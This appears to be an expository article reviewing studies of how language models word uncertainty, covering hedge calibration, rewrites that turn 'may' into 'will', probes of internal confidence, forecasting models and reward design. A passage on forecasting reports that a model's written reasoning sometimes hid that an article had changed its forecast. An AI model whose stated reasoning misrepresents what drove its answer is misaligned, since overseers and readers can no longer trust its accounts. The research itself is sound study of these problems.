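A model can estimate the odds of an event well and still mislead people about them. Suppose it correctly puts the chance of a rail strike at 80% and writes "a strike is likely". A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% will underestimate the risk. The model might also write "likely" for one event at 60% and another at 95%, so readers couldn't tell from the word which estimate it had made. A second model summarising the answer may write that the strike "will" happen.

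### What "likely" means to a model

In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) offers the figures of 80% and 65% as an example of the gap between models and people, not as averages for a particular model or group of readers. The article is about a study in the journal *npj Complexity* that he wrote with Zhisheng Tang and Ke Shen, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute. The study compared the percentages that models and people attach to words such as "maybe" and "almost certain". Models and people tended to agree on extremes such as "impossible" but differed sharply on hedges such as "maybe". The models' estimates often shifted when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, and often became more rigid when "she" replaced "he".

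*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found a smaller gap. The researchers tested 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on 11 expressions of probability. They asked each model ten times per expression for the probability that an event described that way would happen. They then compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

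On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but somewhat higher numbers for most other words. People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. The difference averages roughly five points per word, about a third of the gap in Kejriwal's example.

The gap was largest for "possible", which models put at 51% on average and people at 37%. But few readers may take the word to mean about 37%, because earlier studies found that some people put it near zero and others near 50%. People also vary on "likely". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* cites a survey in which the median was 70% and the middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75%. Kejriwal's figures of 65% and 80% would be low and high readings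 of "likely" in that survey.

This variation among people helps explain why most models in Belem, Kelly and colleagues' 2024 study matched common human readings better than the average person did. A model can do better than the average person and still read a phrase several points too high, because individual people are often much further off. Testing phrases without a claim attached also avoids a problem in that study, where a model's assessment of a claim affected how it interpreted the phrase.

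Petridis and colleagues warn that a model's statement that "side effects are unlikely" could mislead readers if the model uses "unlikely" for higher risks than they do. This assumes that the model uses the word for the same probabilities when writing it as when interpreting it. To check this, the researchers gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word to describe that probability. In a separate query, they asked what number the word stood for.

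A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. Even a perfectly consistent model would make some errors, because it has a limited number of words for expressing its confidence. If it divides the scale into *k* equal stretches and returns the midpoint of each, the average error is a quarter of a stretch, or 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its minimum possible error was 1.7 points, and its actual error was 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 6.6 points and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models did worse than if they had always answered 50.

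Large models from 2025 and 2026 can therefore convert a probability into a word and back with little loss, but in ordinary use nobody gives them the probability.

### Whether the words follow the model's confidence

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so that readers could learn what it meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this on 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and five sizes of Qwen3. The models were instructed to hedge according to how uncertain they were. They answered questions from 11 datasets, with questions such as who wrote a book or which gas is in fizzy drinks.

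To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence *s*, the researchers had the model answer the same question another 20 times. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each new answer with the sentence. It gave a score *x* of 0 if they agreed, 1 if they conflicted and 0.5 if the comparison did not apply. The confidence was then

conf(*s*) = 1 − (1/20) Σ *x<sub>k</sub>*

A third model extracted the hedges. On 300 sentences that the researchers had checked by hand, it found every hedge, and 97% of the phrases it extracted were correct. The researchers left out sentences with more than one hedge, as well as hedges that a model had used fewer than ten times. For each remaining hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences containing it.

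The table shows some of these averages for Qwen3-32B.

| Hedge | SimpleQA (hard trivia) | PopQA (people, books and films) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 58% | 66% | 67% | 96% |
| "likely" | 57% | 63% | 66% | 96% |
| "might" | 61% | 55% | 46% | 86% |
| "possibly" | 50% | 50% | 24% | 86% |

The subject of a question was a better guide to this model's confidence than whether it answered with "likely" or "possibly". Across all 11 datasets, its confidence averaged 82% with "likely" and 68% with "possibly", a difference of 14 points. Its confidence with "likely" alone differed by as much as 39 points between datasets. The model was much more confident when it used "possibly" in a science answer than when it used "likely" in a trivia answer.

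Other models had similar trouble. When the researchers used a hedge's average confidence in one part of a dataset to predict confidence in another part, the typical error was 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When they applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's smaller increase, from 8 to 12, is less impressive than it looks because its confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used.

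For most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a steadier signal than which hedge it contains. Most models kept their hedges in a fairly similar order across datasets when the researchers counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions. GPT-5's rankings then had an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. Without "no hedge", the correlation fell to 0.33 for GPT-5 and to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

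A model's hedges do not always match its confidence. On science questions, GPT-5's average confidence was 74% for answers without a hedge and 81% for those with "most likely". Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", although none of its 20 other answers conflicted with that. Telling models in the prompt that they were good at judging their own confidence made the hedges even less distinct.

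### Why repeated answers are a poor guide to open events

Agreement between repeated answers shows how firmly a model favours one answer. That is a reasonable stand-in for confidence about a fact, but not about an open event. If someone asks a model 21 times who will win the 2030 World Cup, it might name Spain every time because it rates Spain the most likely winner. The formula would then give a confidence of 100%, even if the model put Spain's chances at 15%. "Spain could possibly win" would look like a serious understatement, although it is an appropriate hedge for a 15% chance.

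The eclipse of 2 August 2027 would also score 100%, so the measure can't distinguish a settled event from a clear favourite in an open contest. A study of forecasts would have to compare the model's wording with the probability it gives the event, averaged over several requests because single answers are noisy.

SelfAware, one of the 11 datasets, includes some questions about an imagined future. The paper does not report the answers to those questions separately, and repeated answers to them would be just as hard to interpret, because a model could give the answer "nobody can know" every time without assigning any particular probability to the outcome.

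### Hedges in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared hedges with several other measures of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. To learn how native speakers read the hedges, they first had GPT-5 mini write answers expressing varying confidence, such as "I can say with certainty that it's b". For 80 answers in each language, up to ten speakers estimated the lowest and highest chance of being right that the model seemed to give its answer.

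The speakers gave wide ranges, averaging 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers gave unusually high numbers to the weakest phrases, while Japanese speakers gave unusually low numbers to the strongest. Terranova and colleagues therefore represented each phrase as a spread of probabilities. They interpreted new phrases using the ratings of the most similar phrases in their collection, with a typical error of about 7.5 points.

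They then gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Aya Expanse and EuroLLM families. They measured confidence in four ways:

- the probability the model gave to the letter it chose
- how often it chose the same letter in ten attempts
- a hedge it added to its answer
- a percentage it added to its answer

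The letter probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by the repeated attempts, the hedges and then the percentages. Some hedges and percentages were overconfident, but others implied a chance of being right below 25%, the rate expected from guessing at random among four options.

Asking for a hedge may also have affected the underlying probabilities. The calibration error of the letter probabilities averaged 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 with a prompt that asked for a hedge and included five examples. The examples may have caused some of that increase.

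When five of the models had to answer without seeing the options, their hedges and the probabilities of the words in their answers were both poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.49 for the hedges and 0.54 for the probabilities. The AUROC for hedges was 0.56, so a correct answer got more confident wording than a wrong one only slightly more often than chance. Word probabilities probably did worse here because in free text they also reflect fluency.

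*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 80 models with up to 671 billion parameters. It also found that hedges were often better calibrated than stated percentages, and in some cases better than word probabilities. On factual questions, a chatbot's "probably" may be more reliable than its "73%", even though the percentage looks more precise.

Confidence matched accuracy best in English, although the lead over French was too small to be statistically reliable. The models were also more accurate in English, which explains part of the gap, but language still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, and this effect was especially clear for hedges. Results from English alone may therefore overstate how well models hedge in other languages. However, the researchers tested only small and medium-sized models, and the hedges came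 from a separate line in a fixed format, not from ordinary prose.

Readers respond to an answer's length as well as its hedges. Petridis and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer without making the answer more accurate. A long explanation of why Spain should win the 2030 final could have the same effect, even if it began with "possibly".

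### How rewriting changes certainty

People often ask models to summarise or rephrase text, and the model then only has to keep the source's level of certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Models paraphrased both sets, rewrote the scientific findings as news for the *New York Times*, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

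GPT-5.4 mini compared each rewrite with its source, without being told which was which, and judged which, if either, expressed more certainty. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. In a check on 240 pairs, its verdicts correlated with the average human view at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. People agreed only weakly, so some of the changes in certainty depend on the reader.

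Across the five models in the main experiment, the share of rewrites that changed the certainty ranged from 12.5%, when GPT-5.4 nano simplified radiology sentences, to 75%, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote news. Even plain paraphrases of scientific findings changed it 37.5% to 64% of the time. The same judge found a change in 24% of news sentences that people had written about these findings, although those writers had other information and editorial aims.

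Three of the five models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, in both science and medicine. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but strengthened radiology claims three times as often as it weakened them. Llama 3.3 70B was balanced on science but weakened radiology claims more often than it strengthened them.

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two of the tasks, and the direction of change varied even more. The table gives the share of rewrites that were more certain than the source and the share that were less certain. The "weaker" figures are the total share of changed rewrites minus the share that were strengthened.

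| Model | News: stronger | News: weaker | Radiology paraphrase: stronger | Radiology paraphrase: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
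| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

When writing news, GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims about twice as often as it strengthened them, but it did the opposite with radiology reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern. Overstatement is common, but it depends on the model and the material. A GPT-5.4 model judged these changes and may have been biased towards other GPT models, though an older, unrelated scoring method ranked the GPT models in the same order.

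The changes also depended on how certain the source was. Every model in the main experiment except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific claims and weakened 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence has more room to become stronger than weaker. If models treat forecasts this way, a summary of an article that predicts an eclipse and an election result would make the two predictions sound closer in certainty than the article did.

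Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's own view of a scientific claim and how it changed the claim's strength. Habits of style are a more likely cause of the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often used the language of science journalism, with verbs such as "discovered". Random word choice does not explain the changes, because they became more common when the models always picked the most probable next word.

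Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the sentences after one pass and 40% after five. If each pass had an independent 20% chance of permanently strengthening a sentence, the figure after five would be 67%, so some sentences seem less likely to be strengthened than others. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass.

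Instructing models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes strengthened and weakened claims about equally often. In longer texts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims from scientific abstracts, and strengthened claims at least three times as often as they weakened them. The researchers have not checked their method for long texts against human judgments as thoroughly.

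### An illustration: from "may" to "will"

In an invented example, a power company writes that its reactor "may restart in March if the regulator approves the repairs". Suppose approval has a 60% chance and an approved reactor has a 70% chance of restarting in March, so the overall chance of a March restart is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. A model summarises the statement for a newsletter, another summarises the newsletter, and a third writes a headline.

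| Version | Wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | "may restart in March if the regulator approves the repairs" | The restart is open and depends on a decision |
| Newsletter | "is expected to restart in March, pending approval" | The restart is more likely than not |
| Summary of the newsletter | "is due to restart in March" | A schedule now in force fixes the date |
| Headline | "will restart in March" | Nothing needs to be said about how it could fail |

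Each change is small, and all four versions give the same reactor and month, so a check of names and dates would find nothing wrong. The third version makes an open claim sound settled by a plan. A reader of the fourth has no reason to suspect that the restart will probably miss March.

Dropping the condition matters as much as dropping "may". A paraphrase that drops "may" from a radiology report overstates what the radiologist knows about a disease that the patient already has or doesn't have. The headline about the reactor also leaves out a decision that the regulator has yet to make. Readers who knew about that decision could wait for it before relying on the March date.

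A summary can make the opposite mistake and add doubt where there is practically none. For example, it could change "The Moon will cover the Sun over Luxor on 2 August 2027" to "The Moon is expected to cover the Sun".

### Overstatement or uniform hedging?

The rewriting results mostly suggest that models overstate claims, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4's news writing. The studies of hedges give mixed evidence on whether models hedge everything alike. They find a fairly steady difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, which uniform hedging would not produce. But among hedged sentences, the wording is only weakly related to the model's confidence, which is close to what uniform hedging predicts.

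These studies used factual questions, scientific findings and radiology reports, in which "may" nearly always means that the writer doesn't know something already fixed. They did not test whether models choose different words for a contest that is still undecided. If models hedge the same way about future events, a model could estimate one event at 60% and another at 95% and call both "likely". Its answer would look uniformly hedged, and a summary that changed both to "will" would look overstated. Readers could not tell from either text that the model's estimates were far apart.

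## What models represent internally

A model may represent two events differently internally even when it describes both as "likely". Researchers look for such differences with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

### How a probe works

To build a probe for settled claims, researchers would label a set of sentences as settled or open, run a model on them, and record the activations *h* at one layer. They would then search for weights *w* and a constant *b* for which

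*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for settled sentences and close to 0 for open ones. Here σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model itself stays the same, and the researchers check the probe on sentences that they did not use to train it.

A probe can be highly accurate without detecting whether a claim is settled. If every settled sentence is about an eclipse and every open one is about football, the probe may have learned to detect astronomy. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and train a second probe on those labels. If accuracy on the random labels is nearly as high, the original probe may simply have memorised which label goes with each word.

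Even a good probe for the right property does not prove that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations can contain information from earlier processing that later layers ignore. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a 2021 study that did this found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the task.

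Researchers can also use *steering*, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B as it answered multiple-choice trivia questions with an option to abstain. To find the direction, they took the difference between its average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not, all answered correctly. Adding this direction made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

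This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, but the experiment is somewhat circular because Kumaran and colleagues picked the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for the abstain option. The answers to their questions were also already fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the model represents open events differently.

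### A larger model as the answer key

The textbook way to separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty requires many models trained on the same data. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the formula:

H[*y* | *x*] = E[H[*y* | *x*, θ]] + I[*y*; θ | *x*]

H is *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs *y* for an input *x*. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models θ, which counts as aleatory. The second is how much the models' predictions differ, which counts as epistemic. But a chatbot is a single model, so the second term is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula then labels all of the chatbot's uncertainty aleatory, even when it comes from a missing fact.

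Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tried to get around this in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may be uncertain about the next word while a larger one predicts "Sweden" with high confidence. The small model's uncertainty is then probably epistemic. After "Vänern is", both models are uncertain because the sentence could continue in many ways, and the researchers call this uncertainty "aleatoric-like".

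The researchers selected words for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, which is like an even choice among four to eight words. They then trained a probe to predict, from the small model's activations alone, whether the larger model's entropy would be close to zero or in the same range. They trained all the probes on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, and also tested them on other kinds of text. The table gives the AUROC for each, with accuracy in brackets. Guessing would give 0.50 and 50%.

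| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | European Parliament | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and 30B | 0.94 (86%) | 0.88 (80%) | 0.79 (71%) | 0.82 (75%) |
| Llama 7B and 65B | 0.93 (85%) | 0.88 (80%) | 0.81 (70%) | 0.79 (72%) |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 (79%) | 0.80 (71%) | 0.76 (65%) | 0.67 (62%) |

The small model's own entropy could not explain these results, because the best rule based on it alone was right only 54% to 59% of the time on Wikipedia. But the test was easier than real use, because the researchers left out words for which the larger model's entropy fell between the two groups. When they included those words, accuracy for Llama 7B and 65B fell from 85% to about 75%.

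Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They put a possible next word into the prompt as a hint and checked whether the small model copied it, reasoning that a model is more likely to copy the hint when it lacks the relevant fact. This method had an AUROC of about 0.7 for Llama 7B but was no better than chance for Pythia.

### What the stand-in can't show

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found lower uncertainty estimates in larger models with the methods it compared. But a larger model may also lack the relevant fact or be sure of something false. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their "aleatoric" group is a catch-all that includes every word about which both models lack knowledge.

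That is a serious problem for claims about the future. Suppose both models finished training before July 2026. Neither would be sure of the next word after "The 2026 World Cup was won by" or "The 2030 World Cup will be won by". Both prompts would go into the "aleatoric" group, although the 2026 result is settled but unknown to the models and the 2030 result is still open.

The method also measures uncertainty about words rather than events. Almost any model would assign a very high probability to "Cup" after "Nobody knows who will win the 2030 World", even though the outcome is still open. These experiments therefore suggest that a small model can represent whether one particular word is likely to belong in a gap, which is quite different from representing whether an event is still undecided.

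The researchers tried to build a cleaner test by comparing questions that have one right answer, such as who wrote a book, with questions that have many, such as naming a book by a given author. They could not get enough varied questions or reliable behaviour from the models. Even if the test had worked, the questions would have differed in how many correct answers they had, not in whether the answer existed yet.

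### Later tests of the same idea

More recent work has mostly shifted from chance to ambiguity. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) trains a linear probe on clear and ambiguous versions of the same medical question, and calls what the probe detects aleatoric uncertainty. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) give "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because the question doesn't name the championship. But every 2024 championship is over, so a probe that learned this definition would label a settled matter aleatoric, and might not give that label to a clearly worded question about who will win a championship in 2030.

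Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, look for directions in the activations of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral that represent ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they start with words for doubt and certainty, find the direction that makes each word more likely, and subtract the certainty directions from the doubt directions. Steering along the resulting directions can make the models hesitate even on simple questions.

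None of the four categories covers events that nobody has decided yet. The method doesn't require labelled examples, so it would be easy to try with words such as "undecided" and "finalised". A direction made this way might still represent only the vocabulary of news reports about pending decisions. The internal link between years and verb tense, described earlier, wouldn't distinguish settled future events from undecided ones either, since it separates only the past from the future.

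### Stated and internal confidence in forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues probed models while they forecast real events. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on questions from the news. Each prompt contained a question and usually a few news articles. The model generated written reasoning, a short answer such as a name or place, and a probability that the answer was right. An AI research agent ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed its work.

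Across ten attempts at each of 296 questions, the model was right about 37% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of about 50%. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each answer would prove correct, and did the same for two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The table compares the probes' predictions with the models' stated probabilities.

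| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

All three probes were much better calibrated than the models' own stated probabilities. For Eternis-Forecaster, however, the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When the model gave an answer 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it gave 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A simple conversion table could correct much of this overconfidence without access to the activations. The probe had an advantage in calibration because it learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the researchers left the stated probabilities uncorrected.

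The result for GLM-4.5-Air is better evidence of hidden information, because rescaling the answers without changing their order cannot raise AUROC. The probe still led by 0.11 after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had already mentioned a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check cut the lead to about 0.06, which could be due to chance.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how such a gap could arise. It found that in Qwen2.5 7B, one direction in the activations predicted the model's accuracy and another, almost at right angles to the first, predicted its stated confidence. The model's stated confidence may therefore not be based on the information that best predicts whether it is right.

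Eternis-Forecaster's probe also did worse on unfamiliar questions. Its calibration error rose to 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, though the stated probabilities had larger errors on both, at 0.089 and 0.178.

### When evidence changes the forecast but not the reasoning

A model's written reasoning could in principle show whether its forecast is based on a published schedule or on a guess about an open contest. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the reasoning reflects the evidence by removing one article at a time from 354 questions with articles, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three attempts with and without the article.

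Removing the article changed the probability by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning varied no more than it normally did between attempts at the same prompt. A user who read the reasoning in those cases would have seen no sign that the article mattered.

The 23% is a rough figure. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, so they could have missed one important new sentence in a long text. An average of three attempts could also move by five points through chance alone, in which case there was no real effect to find in the reasoning.

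The model acknowledged evidence much more often when the researchers had added it. They inserted a misleading article into the prompts for 489 questions. The model accepted and cited the false evidence in 81% of them, and accepted it without mentioning it in only 12 (2.5%).

The probe followed these changes better than the reasoning did. Across both experiments, it moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which seems too strong. The model computes its stated probability from its activations, so a probe on those activations should often move with it. They did not steer the model along the probe's direction or remove that direction, so they have not shown that the forecast depends on it.

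### Forecasts before any reasoning

The researchers also gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section to make it answer at once. On the main test set, this answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. The stated confidence barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

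The model has thus formed much of its forecast before it writes any explanation. Reasoning mostly strengthened the model's commitment to its first choice. When that choice was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led the model to settle on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The early answers also show how many alternatives the model considers plausible. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable immediate answers to each question, scaled their probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* to add up to 1, and calculated the spread:

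*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

The spread is 0 if one answer has all the probability and about 2.08 if all eight are equally likely. The researchers then divided the 302 test questions into three equal groups.

| Spread of early answers | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% | Answer immediately |
| Middle | 35% | 39% | Reason first |
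| High | 9% | 13% | Search for more evidence |

The researchers say that reasoning helps in the middle group but barely helps in the high one, yet accuracy rises by four points in both. The evidence for treating those groups differently is therefore the high group's low accuracy and how rarely its articles contained the answer (5% of the time, compared with 16% in the low group). There is better evidence for answering immediately, since a classifier based on the early answers cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

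### Open events or just hard questions?

The low and high groups don't necessarily correspond to settled and open events, because the researchers cut a continuous scale into thirds, and that scale depends heavily on how many answers are plausible. An evenly matched election between two candidates is as open as an election can be, yet its spread is only about 0.69. A question about which of eight courts will hold a hearing could reach 2.08 even if the court had already published the venue.

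One question in the dataset asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and another asks which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Both answers are probably settled by planning well before the event. If a model's early answers are widely spread, it probably lacks the court listing or fixture list. Sarfati and colleagues also interpret a high spread as a sign of missing evidence.

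Nahum and colleagues add another reason for caution, arguing that variation in a model's answers reflects both ambiguity in the question and gaps in the model's knowledge. An unclear question, a fact the model lacks and a match not yet decided could all produce the same spread of answers.

To tell hard questions from open ones, researchers could label each news question by whether its answer was already fixed on the date of the forecast, then compare settled and open questions with similar numbers of plausible answers. They could also give the model every relevant document published before that date. A court listing should reduce the spread for the hearing almost to zero, but no document can do this for an evenly matched game that hasn't been played. If most of the high group's questions narrowed to one answer, the group would consist mainly of hard questions, and if most stayed spread out,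 mainly of open ones.

This test still couldn't separate a covered coin from one about to be tossed, because both have a spread of 0.69, but a probe might be able to. Lepori and colleagues found directions for possible and impossible events by averaging the differences in activations between paired sentences, then tested those directions on sentences from other datasets. Researchers could do the same with the paired puzzles proposed earlier, by finding a direction from coin tosses and testing it on secret votes. They would need a control in which the time of an irrelevant event, such as the referee's lunch, changes, to check whether the probe only detects which of two times comes first.

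The final step would be to steer the model along that direction. In the earlier puzzle about a witness who saw heads before the toss, the model's estimate should stay at 50%. If steering towards "settled" made the model rely on the witness's report and raise its estimate towards 100%, the model would be using the direction to determine whether old evidence still counts. If the unsteered model also used the same wording for finished and future tosses, it would represent a distinction that it does not express.

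## Training models to word the future better

Part of the overstatement in models' answers comes from how developers train them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice exam questions. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, the share rose to 65%, and six of the nine models used phrases such as "I'm certain" significantly more often than phrases such as "I'm not sure". Answers with confident phrases were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for hedged answers, so the confident answers were more reliable, but far less reliable than "I'm certain" implies.

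Readers also treat a statement as confident when it has no words marking confidence or doubt. In a trivia game, participants relied on such plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers with confident phrases. Other participants played 50 rounds in which the model's wording was reliable except in five early answers. After five confident wrong answers, they made the right choice in 86% of the remaining rounds, compared with 98% after five correct answers that were needlessly hedged.

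Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people choose the better of two answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Models hedged more often than they expressed certainty without this training, but expressed certainty more often with it. An openly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

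The human choices used to train that reward model show a bias against hedging but no preference for confident phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The gap in hedging is small, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because their content was worse. The reward model's scores are clearer evidence because Zhou and colleagues tested different phrases with the same questions.

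The 47% figure is now out of date. Leading models from 2025 and 2026 hedge readily when asked, but the hedges they choose only loosely match their confidence. It is also less clear which way human ratings bias forecasts. Alur and colleagues suspected that the ratings reward caution, because the forecasts they saw drifted towards 50%. Raters could dislike both "I'm not sure" in a trivia answer and 97% in a forecast. Developers have also added a kind of training that needs no human raters, and it encourages overconfidence for a different reason.

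### When only right answers count

Reasoning models learn largely from questions that a program can mark, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this treats a lucky guess like a confident right answer, and an admission of ignorance like a mistake. A guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" gets 0. If the program checks only for a name, "Spain will win" and "Spain are slight favourites" earn the same reward, so nothing discourages the more confident wording.

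Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how this reward affects confidence. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, the average probability it gave to its own answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model got more problems right, but its overconfidence, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

They also offer a proof that training for correctness drives a model to put all its probability on a single text, but the proof only shows that this is one of the best solutions. If two texts both contain the right answer, any split of probability between them earns the full reward. The experiment therefore gives better evidence than the proof does that this training makes models more confident.

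### A reward for honest probabilities

Developers can instead reward a model for its stated probability *p*. Let *y* be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not, and let the reward be

*R* = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

which is 1 minus the Brier score for that claim. Suppose the true chance is *t*. With probability *t* the model loses (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *t* it loses *p*². The expected loss is

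*t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*² = *t* − 2*tp* + *p*² = (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)

so the expected reward is

E[*R*] = 1 − *t*(1 − *t*) − (*p* − *t*)²

The model controls only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *t* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the honest probability is the best one to state. The numbers below are for an event with a 70% chance.

| Stated probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Expected reward |
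|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that predicts it with 100% probability scores better, if it happens, than a model that reports its actual estimate of 70%. But it scores worse in the other 30% of cases, and over many events those losses outweigh the gains.

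### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

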